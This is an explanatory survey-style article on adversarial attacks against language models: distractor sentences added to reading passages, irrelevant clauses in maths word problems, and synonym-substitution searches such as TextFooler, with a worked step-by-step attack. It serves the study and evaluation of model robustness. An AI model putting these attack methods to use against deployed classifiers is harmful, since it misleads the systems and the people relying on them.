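# Adversarial examples for natural language classifiers and generation models

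## The tasks, the models and the two kinds of failure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a machine-learning model err while the correct answer stays clear to a person. The idea comes from computer vision, where researchers found that changes too faint for the eye to notice could make an image classifier name the wrong object. A few years later, researchers began attacking text models too. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) credits the first such attack on neural networks for text to *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). Jia and Liang added one misleading sentence to a passage, which cut the average score of sixteen question-answering models from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural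 Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes large language models as vulnerable to adversarial manipulation.

Text generators can also fail without an adversary. Given an ordinary opening paragraph, a generator may repeat one phrase until it reaches its length limit, or drift into gibberish. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) named this failure degeneration, meaning output that turns bland, incoherent or repetitive.

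### Reading comprehension and natural language inference

In reading comprehension, a model must answer a question using a given passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard dataset, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the passage. For example, one passage describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity", and the correct answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity". A reader has to find the right sentence and see that "under" indicates a cause rather than a place.

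SQuAD has two scores. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is identical to a reference answer. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared tokens, a token being the word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit. Precision is the share of the predicted tokens that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference tokens that occur in the prediction, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

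Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the prediction is "monsoon trough". The scorer ignores articles, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4 and F1 is about 0.67, while exact match is zero. When a question has several reference answers, the scorer takes the best match, then averages over all questions. Human answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to minor differences like the one in this example, not to real disagreement about the answer.

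Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and leaves open whether some puppies are running to catch a stick. This example comes from the instructions for SNLI, the Stanford corpus. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues collected its 570,152 sentence pairs by asking online workers to write hypotheses for photo captions (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). Williams, Nangia and Bowman used the same method for MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs covering ten genres of written and spoken English (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). Both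 corpora are still in use, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) used them to test large language models.

NLI labels record what people would ordinarily conclude, which is a looser standard than logic. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" conflict only if they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by tying both sentences to a single photograph, then had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases, but all five agreed in only 58%. Since people sometimes disagree about unedited pairs, an attacker who edits one can't assume that the original label still holds.

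### From a sentence pair to a label

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT, a network that became a common target for attacks and is typical enough to serve as an example of how such models work.

Software first cuts the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. For NLI it joins premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a marker between them and another at the very front. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. That vector is the sum of three learned ones, for the token itself, for its position and for the sentence it belongs to. Layer after layer, the network recomputes each vector using all the others, so that the vector for "bank" comes to depend on the words on both sides of it. At the end, the network multiplies the front marker's vector by a table of learned weights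 to get one score $s_k$ per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction would become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model would answer entailment. Training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the labels that people gave. This does not force the scores to depend on how the two sentences relate. If a word in the hypothesis predicts the label well enough, the model will learn to use it.

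For SQuAD, the same network gives each passage token $i$ a score $s_i$ as the start of the answer and each token $j$ a score $e_j$ as its end. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the program then returns the span with the highest $s_i + e_j$ that does not end before it starts. It has to return some span, so any sentence an attacker adds to the passage adds candidate answers.

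### From a text so far to the next word

A generator contains a similar network with one restriction: each token's vector may draw only on the tokens to its left. Its output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one, written $P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps,

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

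The network supplies only probabilities. A separate procedure, decoding, chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which is fast but can miss the most probable text. Suppose token A has probability 0.5 and its best successor 0.4, while token B has probability 0.4 and its best successor 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a pair of probability 0.20, although the pair starting with B has probability 0.36. Checking every continuation is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives about $6 \times 10^{44}$ continuations ten tokens long. Beam search is the usual compromise. It keeps the $b$ most probable partial texts, extends each by one token, keeps the $b$ most probable results and repeats. With $b = 2$, it would have found the pair starting with B.

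The alternative is to draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability. The temperature, written $t$, controls how random the draw is by dividing every score by $t$ before the softmax. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.51. When $t$ is near zero, sampling is almost the same as greedy decoding.

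### What makes an altered input a fair test

Jia and Liang describe an adversary as a function $A$ that takes a passage $p$, a question $q$, the right answer $a$ and, if the attack needs it, the model $f$, and returns a new triple $(p', q', a')$. A person must judge $a'$ to be the correct answer to $q'$ given $p'$, so that a model that answers differently has actually made an error. The new triple must also stay close to the old one, so that the attacker can't simply swap in a harder question.

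Standard accuracy is the average score over a test set $D$,

$$\text{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big((p,q,a), f\big),$$

where $v$ is the F1 score of the model's answer for SQuAD, or simply 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one in NLI. Adversarial accuracy is the same average after the adversary has altered each item:

$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f), f\big).$$

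Accuracy under attack depends on both the model and the attack. A more thorough search through the same permitted alterations could lower it, so the measured value is an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy.

Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the error the adversary wants. It is easy to convert to accuracy under attack when the adversary attacks only items that the model had right. For example, a classifier with 90% standard accuracy that faces an 80% success rate has an accuracy under attack of $0.9 \times 0.2$, or 18%.

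"Close" is the harder word to define. Pixel values in an image are continuous, so we can define closeness by requiring that the attacker's change $\eta$ alter no pixel by more than some tiny $\epsilon$. The object in a photograph is spread over thousands of pixels, and no single pixel determines whether it is a dog. Text is discrete, so the smallest possible change is to one character or word, and a single word may determine what a sentence means. "You need to install Ubuntu" and "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" differ by two letters and give opposite advice.

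*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) argues that because two different texts are never truly indistinguishable, an attacker has to state which kind of closeness is meant. It lists four constraints: the change preserves the meaning, keeps the text grammatical, alters few characters, and does not make a reader suspect tampering. A change can meet one constraint and violate another. In Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", changing "summer's" to "winter's" keeps the grammar but alters the meaning. Changing "Shall I" to "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning, but anyone who knows the sonnet will notice. Even a change that preserves meaning can change the correct label, as replacing "why" with "wherefore" can when the task is to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Comparing the success rates of two attacks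 with different constraints is therefore a poor way to judge which one searches better.

Attacks also differ in how much of the model the attacker can see. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. With white-box access, the attacker can also read the model's parameters and gradients, which measure how the error would change if each number inside the network moved slightly. Black-box attacks vary in the outputs they require. One of Jia and Liang's attacks needs only the model's answers, while another needs the probabilities behind them, which some systems don't reveal. White-box access helps less with text than with images, because changing a word's vector in the direction the gradient indicates may produce a vector that matches no actual word, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

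### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model can fail on altered input in two opposite ways. One is oversensitivity, which means changing the answer when the meaning has not changed. *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (2024) gives the premise "There were beads of perspiration on his brow", which entails both "Sweat built up upon his face" and "The sweat had built up on his face". A model that labels the first hypothesis entailment and the second neutral is oversensitive. The classic image attacks exploit the same fault, since the original and altered pictures look alike to a person but the classifier gives them different labels.

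Overstability means treating two texts alike when their meanings differ. Jia and Liang illustrate it with "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". Only the first could answer a question about where Tesla moved in 1880. A model that relies on shared words may also accept the second.

Their attack targets overstability, though it is easily mistaken for a test of oversensitivity because the right answer stays the same while the model's answer changes. The added sentence changes the meaning of the passage by introducing a fact about someone else, and the model errs because it fails to distinguish that fact from the one the question asks about. They chose this design because testing for oversensitivity requires reliable paraphrases, and most edits to a sentence change its meaning. An attack on overstability can use those edits.

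One model can have both faults. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018), Niu and Bansal tested a system that writes replies in technical-support chats, scoring how far the technical verbs in its replies overlapped with those in the real ones. The system scored 5.94 out of 100 on normal input. Machine-made paraphrases of the input lowered the score significantly, to 4.25, although the change should not have mattered. Negating the main verb left the score at 6.06, although a system that registered the "not" should have replied differently and lost overlap. The measure is crude, since the system seldom matched the real reply even on normal input, but either fault alone does not easily explain the contrast. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) reports the same combination in automatic essay scorers.

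### Chosen inputs and ordinary inputs

Degeneration can occur without altered input. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI generator from 2019, a short news-style opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with $b = 32$ produced a sentence that repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Drawing tokens at random from the same model's full distribution, with the same opening, produced nonsense about Bolivian cattle. (Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the most probable tokens.) Only the decoding differed, so it must account for the difference between the repetition and the nonsense. The comparison doesn't explain why the network gives repetition such a high probability.

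Studies of the two failures support different claims. An adversarial study needs only one valid example to show that a model makes errors close to inputs it handles correctly. It does not show how often users would send such text, because its examples come from a deliberate search. An unsuccessful search does not show that a model is safe either, since that would require a proof covering every permitted alteration.

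A study of degeneration on ordinary prompts can estimate how often the failure occurs for a given model, decoding method and source of prompts. Holtzman and colleagues based their main measurements on 5,000 generated passages, each continuing the opening of a web document that the model had not seen in training. Scoring such text is difficult because a story has no single correct continuation. Researchers therefore count repetitions, compare the text's probability with that of human writing, or ask people to rate it.

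The categories can overlap, because an attacker may search for an input that sends a generator into a loop. The cases differ in how the input came about, which you can't tell from the output alone. A screenshot of a chatbot repeating itself is good evidence that the loop happened, but not of why, unless the full input and the decoding settings are also available.

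## Adding misleading sentences to a passage

Jia and Liang added one sentence $s$ to the end of the passage $p$ and left the question $q$ unchanged, which turns the item $(p, q, a)$ into $(p + s, q, a)$. The answer $a$ stays correct as long as $s$ doesn't contradict it. They avoided the middle of the passage, where a new sentence could separate a pronoun from the noun it stands for, and the beginning, where readers expect a statement of the topic.

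### Four ways to write the sentence

Their main attack, ADDSENT, produces a grammatical sentence that resembles the question. It takes four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms from WordNet, a database of word relations, and swaps names and numbers for nearby words in a table of word vectors. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to change, the item stays as it was.
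2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one fake answer for each by hand. The real answer here is a proper noun that their software could not classify further, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
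4. Five online workers separately correct the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer. The program tries each surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

ADDONESENT uses the same sentences but picks one surviving version at random, so it needs no access to the model at all.

ADDANY gives up on grammar. It starts from ten random common words and improves them one position at a time. For each position, the program tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each possible answer $\hat{a}$. It keeps the word that makes the expected F1 score lowest:

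$$\sum_{\hat{a}} P(\hat{a} \mid p + s, q) \, F_1(\hat{a}, a).$$

The search needs these probabilities because changing one word usually doesn't change the model's top answer, so the score of the top answer alone would rarely show whether a change had helped. The search ends when the top answer shares no token with the right one, or after six passes over the ten positions, with four extra random starts after the third pass. The result is gibberish full of question words. The program has to run a new search for every question, unlike later attacks that reuse one fixed trigger. ADDCOMMON is the same search without the question words among the candidates.

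### Scores for models and for people

Jia and Liang ran the attacks on 1,000 questions drawn at random from SQuAD's development set. While designing them they worked with two neural networks, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each as a single model and as an ensemble, which combines several trained copies. The F1 scores were:

| Model | Original | ADDSENT | ADDONESENT | ADDANY | ADDCOMMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
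| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 | 7.6 | 38.9 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 | 41.8 | 11.7 | 51.0 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 4.8 | 41.7 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 | 2.7 | 52.6 |

Under ADDANY, the four models' average score is 6.7. Jia and Liang then ran the two sentence attacks on twelve published models that they had not used during development. Across all sixteen models, ADDSENT lowered the average from 75.4 to 36.4, and ADDONESENT lowered it to 46.6. ADDSENT lowered every model's score by at least 27 points. Since it also worked on the twelve new models, its success can't be due to quirks of the four used to develop it.

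These errors count against the models only if people can still answer the altered items correctly. Three online workers answered each item, and their majority answer scored 92.6 on the original passages, 79.5 under ADDSENT and 89.2 under ADDONESENT. The ADDSENT figure exaggerates how far the added sentences mislead people, because the attack counts the worst result over up to five versions of an item, and each version is another chance for an ordinary mistake. If a group got 5% of ordinary items wrong, the chance of at least one error in five independent attempts would be $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, even if the added sentences misled nobody. The workers' answers support this explanation. When they were right on the original passage but wrong under ADDSENT, they took their answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time.

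ADDONESENT compares people and models more fairly because each sees one version. People's scores fell by 3.4 points, and the sixteen models' scores fell by 28.8 points on average.

Jia and Liang also read 100 of the ADDSENT items that had misled the BiDAF ensemble to check whether the added sentence contradicted the correct answer. It did in one item, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". They found no contradiction in 100 ADDANY items.

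### Do the models match words?

Jia and Liang attribute the errors to overstability, meaning that the models match words with the question and miss the changed one. When the four main models answered wrongly under ADDSENT, they chose a span in the added sentence 96.6% of the time. But they may have chosen that sentence for a reason other than shared words, such as its position at the end of the passage.

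Better evidence comes from comparing the questions a model still answered correctly after the sentence was added with those it got wrong. If models match words, they should do better when the original passage repeats the question's wording. For the BiDAF ensemble, the question and passage shared a run of four words in 41.5% of the successes and 21.0% of the failures. Models should also do better on short questions, because ADDSENT always changes at least one word, which leaves little overlap between a short question and the added sentence. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes and 11.8% of the failures.

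Other results fit less well. ADDCOMMON doesn't aim for overlap with the question, yet it lowered the average of the four models to 46.1. The attacks also transferred differently between models. ADDSENT sentences chosen to mislead one model lowered the others to between 31.6 and 40.3, about as low as sentences chosen for those models. ADDANY sequences sharply lowered the score of the model they targeted but left the others at between 44.9 and 60.9, except that sequences made for the BiDAF ensemble lowered the single BiDAF to 25.0. If ADDANY worked simply by repeating question words, its sequences should have transferred about as well as the ADDSENT sentences. All four models seem to be misled by sentences that resemble the question, and ADDANY's search seems to also find weaknesses specific to one model.

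Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2019) put the word-matching claim to a stricter test in *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples* by making passages easier. They used RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from school English exams, and appended the question and its correct answer, word for word, to the end of each passage. A model that looks for overlap with the question should have found the answer easily, but none of the five models gained more than two points. All of them, including a version of BiDAF adapted to multiple choice, stayed between 42% and 45%.

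A network design that was misled by overlapping sentences on SQuAD made almost no use of them on RACE. The most likely reason is that training on SQuAD rewards matching words more than training on RACE's exam questions does. The same networks easily learned to match words when Parikh and colleagues trained them on passages with explicit hints. Accuracy on such passages rose to between 95% and 99%, while accuracy on ordinary RACE questions fell to between 27% and 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The comparison with SQuAD isn't clean, since the answer format differs and the RACE models were weak to begin with, but it agrees with Jia and Liang's finding that retraining on ADDSENT sentences protected BiDAF only against very similar ones.

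### Large language models and irrelevant context

Large language models are harder to mislead with shared words alone. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that the models tend to ignore this overlap but follow a false chain of reasoning if it looks complete. In one example, the question is who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The real paragraphs identify the game as *Spy Hunter* and the remake's creator as Adam Dawes. Two invented paragraphs describe a 1983 game by Atari and a 2003 remake by Jonathan Fields. The developer's name is the only detail that conflicts with the question, and GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields".

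The invented paragraphs replaced irrelevant ones, so the passages did not get longer. Bhuiya and colleagues discarded the contradictory items they found on inspection, and the people in their user study had no difficulty finding the right answers. The models' F1 scores fell by up to 45% in relative terms. As with ADDSENT, the models miss one decisive detail, but the misleading text has to be much more convincing.

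Most later work moved to arithmetic, where answers are easy to check. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built GSM-IC from 100 problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They added one irrelevant sentence to each, such as the shoe size of somebody's neighbour, and varied its topic, the people it named and the size of its number. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to write out its steps, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Sentences on the topic of the problem lowered accuracy more (to 63.1%) than unrelated ones (to 80.7%).

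Shi and colleagues also found that the model solved only 6% of the problems regardless of which of their sentences was added. This is adversarial accuracy for an attacker who may choose any sentence on the list. The figure sounds worse than it is, because the 4,000 test items include about 40 versions of each problem, and a model that erred at random on 28% of items would almost never get all 40 right. The 6% therefore means that the model's errors cluster on certain problems. The model was usually able to solve the altered problems, since the right answer was among 20 drawn for each item 99.7% of the time.

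In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added clauses that seem relevant to math word problems but don't change the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On GSM-NoOp, a set of 5,000 such problems, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, compared with 94.9% without the extra clause. The reasoning model o1-preview fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%.

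Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason. The experiment alone can't establish that, because the added clause lengthens the problem, introduces a number the solution doesn't need, and suggests an operation, all at the same time.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving*, separated these effects. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released GSM-NoOp, so Qu and Gomes rebuilt it. For each problem template, a language model proposed three clauses and a person chose one that left the answer alone but could plausibly distract. They also wrote a neutral clause containing the same number, and another without any digits, both matched for length. The share of correct answers, in per cent, was:

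| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 85.9 |
| Neutral, no digits | 94.1 | 85.6 |
| Neutral, same number | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Seemingly relevant | 78.0 | 55.6 |

Of the 17 points that Llama lost, about one was due to the extra length, about four to the unneeded number and the remaining twelve to the meaning of the clause. A model that attended only to the presence of numbers could not pick up that meaning.

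Qu and Gomes then looked for the error inside the network. They took problems that Llama solved with the neutral clause but not with the distracting one, and copied its internal vectors for the neutral version into its processing of the distracting version. Up to layer 22 of 80, the copy carried over the full effect of the neutral clause. By layer 36 it had almost no influence, which means that the network had already extracted its plan from the problem. Their other experiments had identified these same layers as where the model determines which operations to perform. They also found 134 attention heads there (components that pass information between tokens) whose output worked against the distracting clause. Doubling that output corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for random heads elsewhere. The model evidently has some means of counteracting the clause, but it is often too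 weak.

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on artificial problems with controlled amounts of irrelevant material. They found that this material made the models worse at arithmetic as well as at choosing which steps to take.

### Results on models from 2025

Qu and Gomes's study used models from 2024. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of newer models, evaluated seven reasoning models on eleven datasets. Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before answering. Each question came alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, or with a distractor that a language model had written to resemble the question. The average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 9.0% with random documents, 19.6% with random chats and 38.3% with the question-like distractors.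 The other six models' scores fell by between 30.3% and 80.6% with the question-like distractors.

The losses behind these averages vary widely by task. With question-like distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that draw on several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight and produces a relative loss of 38%. An ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls from 80.2 to 57.0, a relative loss of 29%. They filtered out distractors that might help the model. A fair test also requires checking that people still reach the original answer, as Jia and Liang did.

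Lee and colleagues found that models were less accurate on noisy items when they used more reasoning tokens, and attribute the errors to the extra reasoning. The items themselves could also explain this pattern, since an item that confuses a model may lead it both to reason longer and to answer incorrectly.

Smaller studies also found losses in models from this period. *BanglaMATH* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on school problems in Bangla, and both lost about 20% in accuracy when a problem contained two irrelevant numbers. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that its distractors reduced several models to nearly zero on one benchmark, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost little.

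### Understanding, or assumptions about the passage

A model may fail these tests because it misunderstood the text, or because it understood the text but treated everything in it as being there for a reason, which is usually a fair assumption for a reader to make. The second explanation is more plausible for some distractors than for others.

The argument is weak for ADDSENT. The question asks about ABC and the added sentence is about NBC, so the sentence can't be the answer, whatever the writer's purpose was. A model trained on SQuAD may well have learned to assume that only one sentence in a passage will closely resemble the question. But the model is then using that assumption instead of reading the sentence, and the people in Jia and Liang's study hardly needed it. The same reasoning applies to the example of the game developed by Atari instead of Bally Midway.

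The mistake is easier to excuse in the kiwi problem. The problem never states that small kiwis still count toward the total, so a reader has to know this and also accept that the writer mentioned their size for no purpose. People ordinarily expect a speaker to be relevant, which the philosopher Paul Grice made one of his maxims of conversation. (*Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026) uses the same maxims to build distractors for questions about images.) Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training problems contained only necessary information. If so, it is reasonable for a model trained on them to try to use every number.

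Some GSM-NoOp items are arguably unfair. In one, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is \$60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered \$39. A careful person might also leave them out, because the "if" makes the donation look like a condition of the question. The wording of another item does not excuse the error. The question is what a shopper should pay now, with a note that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview calculated last year's bill.

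GSM-IC has the opposite weakness. *DIMSUM* (2025), a study of how the clauses of a problem relate to one another, left the dataset out because sentences like the one about shoe size are unconnected to the rest of the story and make the text nearly incoherent. Such sentences are also easier to ignore. The most harmful distractors are therefore those a reader has most reason to think relevant, so a large drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without human scores on the same items. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores for GSM-NoOp. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children and even adults less accurate.

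Models may make these errors because they assume that every detail in a problem is relevant. One way to test this is to tell the model that it may ignore irrelevant information. When Shi and colleagues did so, accuracy on GSM-IC rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the added sentences. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead showed models eight solved problems in which the correct solution ignored the extra clause. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. An assumption that models can drop when told to therefore explains only a small part of the errors. Some of the remaining errors could still come from a habit learned in training that persists despite the instruction, rather than from a failure of comprehension.

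*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) provides independent evidence for such a habit. It reviews 213 studies and finds that the most popular collections of word problems consist mainly of ones that can be solved without considering the real situation. The newest models it tested, including GPT-5, solved problems of this sort almost perfectly but did worse when the situation was problematic or made no sense.

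A sentence that has nothing to do with the question can also affect a model's output, and neither misunderstanding nor an expectation of relevance easily explains why. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered a model's score for "Berlin", measured before the softmax, by 1.1. That would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a third if the other scores stayed the same. Putting "The capital of France is Paris" first raised the score by 1.8. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) had already reported a similar contrast. Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" as continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of", but favoured "Spanish" when a sentence about Russian in Russia came first. An earlier sentence can evidently indicate what sort of text the model is continuing, even when it contains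 no evidence about the answer.

Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the harm from unrelated sentences to about ten attention heads per model, roughly 1% of the total. When they stopped these heads from attending to the added text, the models regained an average of 57% of their lost accuracy across four tasks and still used helpful text well. Some distraction therefore seems to come from interference inside the network, which understanding the passage better would not necessarily fix. They traced these circuits in five open models with at most eight billion parameters, and nobody has yet shown that the same mechanism explains the errors of a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro.

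## Replacing words and characters, and whether the meaning survives

An attacker can also edit the words already in a text, for example by replacing "film" with "movie" or misspelling it. Such edits test for oversensitivity. Jia and Liang avoided testing for this because reliable paraphrases are hard to produce, and later attacks did not fully solve that problem. Against older classifiers, programs could find an edit that changed the answer for almost any input. It is much less clear how often a person would still have given the original answer after the edit, and success rates depend heavily on how carefully researchers checked this.

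### The four parts of an attack

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes each attack as a combination of four parts, a scheme taken from the software library TextAttack. The goal is to produce either any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The allowed changes are the edits the program may try. The constraints rule out edits that would spoil the example, and the search method determines which edits the program tries and in what order. Two attacks with different names often differ in only one part.

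The simplest rule is to allow any replacement, which is the most effective way to produce errors but usually destroys the meaning. Some attacks imitate human misspellings such as "acheive", or swap characters that look alike, such as a small "l" for a capital "I". Others take synonyms from a dictionary like WordNet, or take the nearest words in a table of word vectors. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, so "fast" and "slow" are close neighbours in an ordinary table. Counter-fitting adjusts the vectors so that synonyms are closer together and antonyms further apart, but each word still has only one vector for all its senses.

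Attacks typically require a replacement word to be the same part of speech as the original and to have a vector close to the original's. Many also use a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, and reject an edit if the sentence's vectors before and after the edit are too far apart.

The search method matters because there are too many combinations to try them all. If each of ten words can be kept or replaced with one of 50 candidates, a sentence has $51^{10}$ versions, about $10^{17}$. A white-box attacker can use gradients to estimate the effect of many swaps at once, as HotFlip does, while a black-box attacker has to query the model and choose the queries well.

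### A greedy search, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, a greedy search that many later studies use for comparison. The following example of such a search uses invented sentences and probabilities. The premise is "Two men are repairing a car beside the road" and the hypothesis is "Some people are fixing a vehicle outdoors". The model gives the correct label, entailment, a probability of 0.92.

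1. The program deletes each content word of the hypothesis in turn and reads off the probability of entailment. It is 0.70 without "fixing", 0.78 without "vehicle", 0.85 without "people" and 0.90 without "outdoors". Deleting "fixing" does the most damage, so the program starts there.
2. It looks up the nearest words to "fixing" in a counter-fitted table and gets "repairing", "mending", "correcting", "solving" and "fixture".
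3. It drops "fixture", which is a noun, and "solving", which the sentence encoder scores as too far from the original.
4. It tries the other three on the model. "Repairing" raises entailment to 0.95, because the premise uses the same word. "Mending" lowers it to 0.81 and "correcting" to 0.58. The program keeps "correcting". Entailment is still the top label, so the search continues.
5. Two candidates for "vehicle" pass the filters. "Automobile" gives 0.55. "Transport" gives 0.44, which is below the 0.47 for neutral, so the label changes and the program stops.

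The search took ten queries: one for the original, four deletions and five replacements. It needed the model's probabilities but not its parameters.

The result is "Some people are correcting a transport outdoors". "Correcting" is a synonym of "fixing" only in the sense of fixing a mistake. A patient reader might guess the intended meaning and still answer entailment, while another might reasonably answer neutral. The program didn't choose "mending", a proper synonym that was available, because it did less damage. This is a general problem with such searches, because the replacements that change the meaning tend to be the ones that change the model's answer. A search for damage will therefore select whatever bad replacements the filters let through.

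### Other sources of candidates and other searches

BERT-Attack is also greedy, but it takes its candidate replacements from a language model's predictions of which words would fit the position. A word that fits can still change the sentence's meaning, since "good" and "bad" both fit "The film was ...".

A genetic search changes the fourth part. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes its version. The program creates a population of altered texts with random replacements and scores each by how far it lowers the probability of the right label. The best fifth pass unchanged into the next generation. The program creates each of the others from two texts in the better half, taking each replaceable word from one or the other and occasionally using a new candidate. Unlike a greedy search, this can find replacements that work only in combination,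 but it is slow. An earlier genetic attack took 2,477 seconds per text on IMDB film reviews. Zhao and colleagues cut this to 98 seconds with TAMPERS, which first uses a greedy search to find a few vulnerable words, then runs the genetic search on only those words, restoring as many of the originals as it can.

The attacks were tested on a BERT classifier with two sets of reviews. IMDB reviews average 225 words, and MR reviews average 19. One of the attacks, PWWS, is a greedy method that replaces words with WordNet synonyms.

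| Attack | IMDB accuracy | IMDB words changed | MR accuracy | MR words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | – | 96.6% | – |
| PWWS | 1.7% | 5.1% | 14.7% | 14.5% |
| TextFooler | 0.8% | 8.7% | 7.0% | 18.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 3.3% | 6.6% | 11.3% | 14.8% |
| TAMPERS | 0.3% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 9.6% |

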